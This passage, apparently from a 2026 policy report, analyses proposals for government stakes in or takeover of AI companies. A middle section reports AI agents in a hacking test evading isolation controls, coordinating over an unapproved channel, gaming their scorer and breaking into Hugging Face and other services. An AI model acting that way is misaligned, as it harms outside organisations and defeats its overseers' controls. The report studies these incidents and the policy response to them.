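Other studies found very little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect in any occupation and could rule out average changes of more than 1 percent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Both studies predate the models of 2026, and a study of people in work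 can easily miss graduates who were never hired. All these findings would make sense if AI had reduced entry-level hiring in a few professions but not many established workers had yet lost their jobs to it.

### Fear before losses

Voters were worried before any of these studies appeared. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and 64 percent expected fewer. A year later Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about several possible harms, and 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, while 77 percent were concerned that it would be used to stir up political chaos. Pollsters who name a harm and ask whether people are concerned about it tend to get high numbers, so Pew's result is the more reliable guide. Neither question was about what the government should do.

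Unemployment is also only one of several complaints about AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentions polling in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres, though their opposition may have little to do with jobs.

Expectations of job losses have influenced politics before large losses appeared in the data. OpenAI proposed a public fund in April and Sanders introduced his bill in June, both before the Stanford economists reported that there was no widespread displacement. But the bill contains little about unemployment. Only one of its ten opening findings mentions it, in describing a proposal by Elon Musk. Sanders mostly uses the others to argue that AI companies built their wealth on the public's books, art and computer code, or to describe public funds that already exist. Politicians would have a much more urgent reason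 to act if unemployment rose sharply, so the proposals of 2026 are weak evidence of what they would do then.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. The bill would create one to hold shares in any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

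Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the government half of the company. If Tarnwell, the invented AI company, had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the government. A founder who had owned 20 percent would then own 10 percent. The government would get half of every class of shares, so founders could not keep control by giving it only non-voting shares.

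The same tax would apply whenever a company issued more shares, even to its own staff, which would make raising money expensive. If Tarnwell sold $30 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. The company would be worth $30 billion more and the government would still own half, so the government's stake would gain $15 billion at the expense of the earlier private shareholders. This would be especially hard on companies that need huge sums for computing.

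A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. The bill would let those directors put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

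With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass it. Shareholders rarely vote on products, so the commission's influence over everyday business would depend on its directors. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expected board members to work to stop decisions that could cause widespread job losses. Stopping such decisions would be state control by the definition used here.

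The bill might not save many jobs, because it would give the government more power over AI companies than over the employers that use their products and decide whether to dismiss workers. Public directors could stop OpenAI from selling a bank a model that could do its clerks' work, but the bank could then download a free one, perhaps from China.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that the new AI company could not share directors or executives with the old business, or lend it money. This separation would be extremely difficult for Google. A company that failed to hand over the shares would still owe them, plus a penalty of only $1 million.

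The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders published it, according to Fortune (2026). BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, shows that the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day and lists no further action by mid-August. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, Sanders would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, and Trump could still veto it.

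### OpenAI's offer and Trump's answers

OpenAI had proposed a milder version in April in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares. Deutscher (2026) explains in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households.

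In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised with Trump the idea of handing over shares, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that he was proposing a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI. Moon (2026) notes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that he also wanted other leading AI companies to contribute 5 percent each. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

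The Sanders bill cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, but exaggerates how much they agree with Sanders. OpenAI has reportedly offered a tenth of what he wants, and the Musk statement he quotes is about government cheques, not shares. OpenAI also had a reason to make a small offer. Kalash calls a stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent possible "political insurance" that would cost a company less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

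Trump liked the idea but had not settled on a plan. On June 5 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. Five days later he said he would soon meet 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss it. Fortune, citing Semafor, reported that his cabinet was divided over what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, the children's savings accounts that Congress created in 2025.

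In an interview with TIME on September 28, Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier AI companies. When the magazine asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced an agreement to give the government shares. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote that a president cannot create a formal sovereign wealth fund by executive order. OpenAI might still be able to give shares to a government department, since departments already hold stakes in other companies without a fund.

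### What each person would get

Investors bought shares in OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by autumn the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The table divides several possible holdings among about 342 million US residents, assuming the government pays out 4 percent of the value each year.

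| Public holding | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 | $8 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,250 | $50 |
| Sanders's whole fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

A 4 percent annual payout on the $42.6 billion stake would come to about $1.7 billion. Split among all residents, that would be about $5 each, which would barely help someone who had lost a $50,000 job. If the money went only to people who had lost work, it would be enough to give 100,000 of them $17,000 each. To pay every resident $1,000 a month, a fund would need about $103 trillion, nearly 15 times Sanders's estimate.

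In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person, based on the bill's 5 percent payout, which would total $350 billion a year. Sanders says the fund would pay for this from company dividends, without selling shares. But private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is more than ten times Anthropic's annualized sales in July, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not making a profit.

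The larger sums also depend on investors valuing the companies just as highly after the government took half. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

A government could help displaced workers without owning any part of an AI company. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a large and permanent fall in demand for labour would probably require long-term income support. He suggested funding it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. A higher capital gains tax would raise money from investors across the economy, so it would not depend on AI developers paying dividends.

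### Intel, U.S. Steel and shares without control

Trump has pointed to Intel as a successful example of government ownership. In August 2025 the government committed $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker, becoming its largest shareholder. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of this came from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips. By April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

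The shares gave the government very little formal power. It got no seat on the board, and Intel announced in 2025 that the government would vote with the board on most matters. But the agreement does put pressure on Intel to keep majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. If Intel gives that up, the government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share. By April, the government's existing shares had roughly quadrupled from about that price, so the purchase would be very costly for Intel's other investors.

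Trump influenced Intel before the government owned any of it. Days before the deal that gave the government a stake, he called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, according to CBS News in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tan then agreed to the deal and kept his job.

The government has much more control over U.S. Steel and hardly any financial interest in it. Its golden share, which kept the Illinois plant open, lets it veto decisions such as moving jobs abroad and closing plants early, according to Lutnick's list of June 2025. This is the clearest recent American example of a government using control of a company to protect jobs, but those jobs are at U.S. Steel itself. The same veto at OpenAI would protect OpenAI's staff, but to protect clerks and programmers at other companies, the government would need a say over what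 OpenAI sells.

### Forty-one companies, and perhaps Nvidia

According to the Cato Institute, the Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies by early December. Many of these were small deals in minerals and chips. The Defense Department agreed to invest $35.6 million for 10 percent of Trilogy Metals, which explores for minerals. The Energy Department let Lithium Americas delay loan payments in return for the right to buy 5 percent of the company. In February the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the government had committed about $10 billion in total, most of it to Intel.

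In these deals the companies received money or easier loan terms. OpenAI's reported offer is unusual because it would give shares away, apparently in the hope of better relations with Washington. The deals are therefore a poor guide to whether other AI companies will follow, since a company with plenty of investors may have no reason to accept the government as a shareholder in return for a grant.

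Trump has also considered a government stake in Nvidia. On November 23, the day Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, he told CNBC that he "would have loved" a stake but did not want to be sued. He then told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint (2026). Semafor reported on December 1 that he had raised the idea privately with officials but not with Nvidia. It is unclear what the government would offer in exchange, because Nvidia has received no grants like Intel's. The subtitle of Primack's *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (2026) says that free-market capitalism ended long ago.

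### An owner that also makes the rules

DeHaven's main objection is that the government cannot treat companies fairly if it owns some of them. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. For example, if it owned 10 percent of Nvidia and an export ban took $200 billion off the company's market value, the government would lose $20 billion on paper. Officials might then hesitate to impose a ban that national security required. Trump's own finances add to the problem, since CBS News reports that he holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

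The conflict would be more serious with a larger stake. A yearly payout of $1.7 billion from OpenAI would be about 0.03 percent of federal receipts, too little to affect the budget, though even a stake that small could influence a president who had put his name on the cheques. The $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund would be almost 7 percent, and Congress would find it hard to pass any law that reduced it. Part of that money would come from selling software that replaces workers, so the government would profit from the job losses the fund was meant to offset.

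Kalash's proposed fund would keep the shares away from the departments that regulate AI companies or buy from them, and he would not exempt the companies from competition or liability law. These rules would reduce the conflict that DeHaven describes, but a fund with few or no votes could not block a company's decisions. Sanders wants the public to have that power, so his commission needs votes, and those votes create the conflict.

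The Cato analyst also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds invest money from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders argues in his bill that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on the work of millions of people. That is a stronger reason to pay writers and artists than to take half of a company that makes robots or runs data centres. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that the $200 million threshold would probably cover many firms besides the industry's leaders.

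David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax". Techdirt is just as critical of Trump, whom it describes as demanding a share of companies in return for not attacking them. It also asks who would lose if AI shares fell. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses. That is true in one sense, because the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, though Congress could do so with other money.

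Democrats plan to investigate Trump's stakes when they take over Congress in 2027, but some would rather improve the system than end it. The Cato Institute lists several former Biden officials who want a permanent national investment fund. Doug Farrar, another former Biden official, called the stakes in AI suppliers a possible "point of leverage" for a future president who wanted to regulate the industry seriously. Intel's agreement limits how a president could vote the government's shares, but the president could still threaten to sell them.

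## July to December 2026: AI agents break into outside systems, and governments respond

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the break-in. Some forecasts of state control had treated an event like this as a likely trigger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, had suggested in 2024 that the government might suddenly take charge after a model hacked a critical system.

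The prediction that a misalignment incident would bring state control comes true only if the incident leads officials to take over some decision that the company used to make. A hearing or a promise would not be enough.

### "Potential nationalization" in a Senate bill

A bill in Congress mentioned nationalization more than nine months before the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold President Biden's 2023 order used. One of the programme's eight tasks would be to "develop proposed options for regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

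The bill would require the department to draw up options. The department would send Congress a plan within 360 days and update it every year, and Congress would have to decide what to do with it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) claims that the department could nationalize the technology if it judged certain dangers probable enough, but the bill contains no such power.

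Other parts of the bill would have more immediate effects. A developer would have to hand over a model's weights, code and training data if the energy secretary asked for them, and could not release the model until it had complied. The fine for disobeying would be at least $1 million a day. But a developer that complied could release its model even if the tests went badly, because the bill sets no pass mark.

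Supporters liked the bill for that reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, welcomed it in a 2025 post, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, as a way for the government to keep up with a fast-changing technology. Unless Congress passes the bill first, it will lapse when a new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

The July break-in would easily meet the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". A model that gave a customer an unauthorised discount might meet it too. If Congress attached stronger powers to this definition, officials could use them after minor failures.

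### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and parts of Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had never released, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

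The agents were trying to do well on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, which should have been working separately, communicated through an unapproved channel. Within four hours they found a way to cheat, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. AFP reported that nearly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also reached four other publicly available services.

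CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, investigated with METR, another independent research group. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The investigators could therefore say little in their 91-page report about why the company had not acted on the earlier signs.

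Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems during tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. METR had already documented dozens of less serious incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The July break-in was unusual mainly because of its scale and because it reached a well-known outside company.

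### Misalignment or a badly built test

All these incidents count as misalignment if the word covers any action that developers did not intend. A more useful distinction is between models that got past a working barrier and models that went through a gap people had left open by mistake.

Meta's case looks like misconfiguration. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that a mistake in setting up the test had given the model internet access. In Anthropic's first three cases, the models similarly reached real organisations from test environments that outside firms had set up wrongly. If someone tells a model to break into a practice target but accidentally connects it to a real one, the model may do exactly what it was told, and misconfiguration is then the better description. The model could still be partly at fault if it had clear signs that the target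 was real and carried on.

OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of misalignment because the agents themselves defeated the isolation. The company called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and treated the break-in as a failure of alignment as much as of security. It also said the models had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate agreed, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But an agent that breaks into a company to get a better test score is misaligned even if it acts carefully and without malice, because it is pursuing a goal its developer did not want.

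If the problem is misconfiguration, inspectors and engineering standards could fix much of it, and the government would mainly need to see how companies run their tests. But if a model gets around properly built barriers, better tests will not be enough, and someone may need the power to halt its training.

The federal government had no good way to use such a power in July. The June 2 executive order offered voluntary checks before release, and the Commerce Department had stopped Anthropic's models in June by restricting who could use them. OpenAI's research model had no customers to cut off, and it did its damage before the company had decided whether to sell it.

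### Inquiries and pauses

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI first disclosed what its agents had done, so its sponsors must have written most of it beforehand. The AI Kill Switch Act followed a day later. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on September 9, was more clearly a response, since its sponsors cited Hugging Face. The bill would have a federal standards agency develop guidelines for tracking agents and checking who built them, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.

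Senator Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach in September. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in cannot have been the original reason.

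The companies restrained themselves more than any federal agency required. OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved a model due for release in October.

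On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later, President Trump wrote that the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

### The accord and the task force

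On September 29 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists the four things each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical dangers
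- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The controls must also keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways, which is the closest the accord comes to mentioning what happened in July. The accord covers training, so unlike the June order it applies to models that a company has not released. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

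The auditor could matter most, because the companies now do much of the testing of their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore hire an auditor that depends on it for business and agree on an easy test.

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has warned against nationalization, is also a member. The group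 has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on deadlines with them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for setting up the controls by December 31. It is to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31 too, according to the White House statement that Reuters reported, so a company could miss that date for the meeting without breaking the agreement.

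Other governments also relied mainly on promises. Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with 10 AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

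### What anyone can enforce

The accord has no penalties. The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might sue a company that advertised an independent audit but never had one. Such a suit would punish the false claim but wouldn't restrict what the company could train.

Binding rules on frontier safety have come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California.

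| Measure | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Whatever the company decides | Nobody outside the company |
| White House accord and its dates | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | Nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force | A report by about February 1 | The president, over his own officials |
| SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
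| RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | New York's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

These state laws mostly give officials the power to get information from AI companies, and they only partly fit the events of July. Under SB 53, for example, a company must report losing control of a model if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody would have to qualify another way, such as through a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could still be disputing whether an incident qualifies when the 15-day reporting deadline passes.

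### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. If every member votes, that takes 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

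Democrats seem able to win over four Republican senators, since several AI bills already have sponsors from both parties. Winning over eleven would be much harder on a bill the president opposes. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign. Lawmakers were already trying to pass limits on chip exports this way in December, by adding them to the annual defence bill.

Congressional investigations will change before the law does, because committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Democrats have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congress could therefore learn more about what happened at OpenAI than METR and Redwood did in their one-week window.

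The leading bills would give the government quite different powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would have covered OpenAI's unreleased model if anyone had judged the risk to be that serious. Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, perhaps without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would leave stricter state laws in place and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

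A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A company that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

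AP reported in December that members of Congress had not agreed on what to include in a final law or whether it should override state rules. Some incoming committee leaders also opposed a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.

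States may act first. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. The industry wants one federal law instead of many state laws, so each new state law gives companies another reason to accept a deal in Congress.

### Why there was no takeover

By early December the break-ins had led to investigations, voluntary pauses, an unenforceable accord and several bills, but no federal official had taken over any decision about OpenAI's training or weights. The prediction has failed so far, though five months is a short time to test it, and Parliament took longer than that to respond to the East India Company's failings.

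Officials may have held back because the incidents did little harm. The known victims were mostly organisations that had to repair their computer systems, and published accounts describe no deaths or blackouts. If so, a worse incident would bring a much stronger response. But in June the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Officials acted faster against possible misuse by foreign spies than against an actual break-in by an American company's agents. The response seems to depend on the kind of threat and on whether officials have a legal power ready to use, as well as on the amount of harm.

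Rivalry with China also made officials reluctant to slow American companies down. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the accord. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, he agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents but rejected wider cooperation, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. But rivalry could also lead the government to take more control of the companies. Aschenbrenner expected it to produce a government project. After a worse incident, a president who feared both China and American companies' models might put the companies under close supervision and tell them to keep working.

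The companies' own restraint may also have helped hold the government back, because officials have less reason to order a pause when a company has already announced one. But OpenAI's August pause did not prevent another escape in September, and nine days after that escape the White House asked the companies for more self-policing. If restraint had been the main reason the government held back, its visible failure should have led to a tougher response. Restraint would matter more in a worse incident if the company responsible refused to stop.

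Trump's views best explain the lack of binding federal rules. He controls the departments that could act without Congress, he can veto what Congress passes, and he thinks the most serious warnings are a hoax. He is also hard to predict, as his change of mind over the June order showed. He could respond to a disaster with anything from another accord to an emergency order, and a different president might act after a much smaller disaster.

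His opponents were not asking for a takeover in response to the break-ins, so his views do not explain why there wasn't one. Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies so that it can share in their wealth, but when he turned to AI that escapes human control, he proposed a ban. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a power to suspend development. A new owner would inherit the same misaligned model and would not know any better how to control it, so people who fear such models mostly want someone to be able to stop them. A worse incident would probably strengthen that demand first. Officials would have a reason to go further if a company ignored an order to stop or could not carry it out.

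## Could a government run an AI company it had taken over?

Anthropic is the easiest company to imagine being taken over, because it had to publish its finances before it began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026. To own and run it, the US government would need legal authority, the model weights, computers, staff, customers, and money to pay the shareholders. It would then have to train a new model before competitors made the old one obsolete.

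### Authority and compensation

The Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling would make it risky for a president to seize Anthropic unless Congress passed a law allowing it. If Congress did, the owners would mostly be left to dispute how much the government owed them. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) points out that the clause sets hardly any limit on what the government can take, which could be land, patents or company shares.

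Just compensation normally means the market price on the day of the taking. Courts base it on what the owner lost, so shareholders would get nothing extra if Claude were worth more to the Pentagon than to anyone else.

A government that only regulates a company usually owes it no compensation, even if the rules cost it a lot of money. In a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Owners usually lose under this test. The Commerce Department's 18-day restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably count as regulation, so Anthropic would have had little chance of getting compensation for its lost sales.

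Model weights are a harder case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the chemical company Monsanto's trade secrets were property, so a government that copied a company's weights might have to pay for them. But Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after Congress had made disclosure a condition of selling pesticides. Congress could try to make AI companies hand over their weights on similar terms. In 2015, however, the Court ruled that permission to sell raisins was not a benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. Judges would have to decide which of the two rulings fits frontier models better.

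### The price

CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.63 trillion on December 3. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The table compares these valuations with the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in the year to September 2025.

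| Purchase | Price | Share of annual federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at its November valuation | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
| Anthropic, at its December 3 share price | $1.63 trillion | 23% |
| Both companies | $2.88 trillion | 41% |
| Anthropic, at its lowest share price (November 25) | $985 billion | 14% |

The cost of a takeover would depend heavily on its date, since Anthropic's price rose by about $645 billion in eight days. It would also depend on the number of shares. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) gives a value of $1.4 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 16.9 billion shares. CNA's figure implies only 13.3 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and lenders. If the government had to pay for those as well, the December price would be almost $2.1 trillion.

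The government could borrow the money, and it would own a valuable business in return. At 4 percent interest, borrowing $1.63 trillion would cost about $65 billion a year.

Porcaro suggests a much cheaper method, in which the government would seize only Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares. Seizing 51 percent of the shares would give the government control of an ordinary company but not of Anthropic, because the founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes, as Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) explains. The Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint most of the directors. Neither share gives its holders any right to profits, so Porcaro thinks compensation might be far below the company's full value, though not zero. A similar approach could work at OpenAI, because a nonprofit with 26 percent of its stock appoints the whole board.

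Porcaro expects lawsuits and admits that a court might be sceptical. The founders could point out that buyers often pay a premium of 20 percent or more above the market price to get control of a company, and that at Anthropic this premium would be over $325 billion. Ordinary shareholders would have a weaker claim, since the prospectus warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. But it did not warn them that a government department might do so, and a judge could well see the whole plan as a way of avoiding the Fifth Amendment.

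A credible threat of seizure would also lower the price. Suppose Tarnwell, the invented AI company, is worth $100 billion, and investors see a 30 percent chance that the government will take it and pay only $50 billion. They would then value it at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50, or $85 billion, even before a seizure. The Supreme Court said in a 1961 case that compensation should not be reduced for any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. But Tarnwell's owners would have to show how much of the fall came from the threat rather than from, say, a competitor's new model.

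### Weights and computers

Officials could copy the weights in a day. They would also need the training data, code and test results, and would have to protect all of it from spies while new people handled it. The weights would lose value quickly. In the May 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier company, expects a model to fall behind other commercial models within about three months. The model might also refuse some of the government's requests because of its training, and removing the refusals would take skilled staff.

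The government would have less trouble keeping the computers running, provided it paid for them. Amazon, Google and other companies own many of the data centres that Anthropic uses, so a government that took over Anthropic would get contracts to use those data centres rather than the buildings themselves. According to A News, the contracts commit Anthropic to spending about $895 billion, of which roughly $70 billion is due within 12 months. The $70 billion alone is more than a third of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders cite for all federal research and development.

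Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. A full takeover would therefore take shares worth some $450 billion from two companies whose computers the government would still need. Amazon and Google would probably honour their contracts, but they might not hurry to offer more capacity. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic warned investors its other facilities might not be able to make up for the loss of a single large data centre.

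### Staff who can leave

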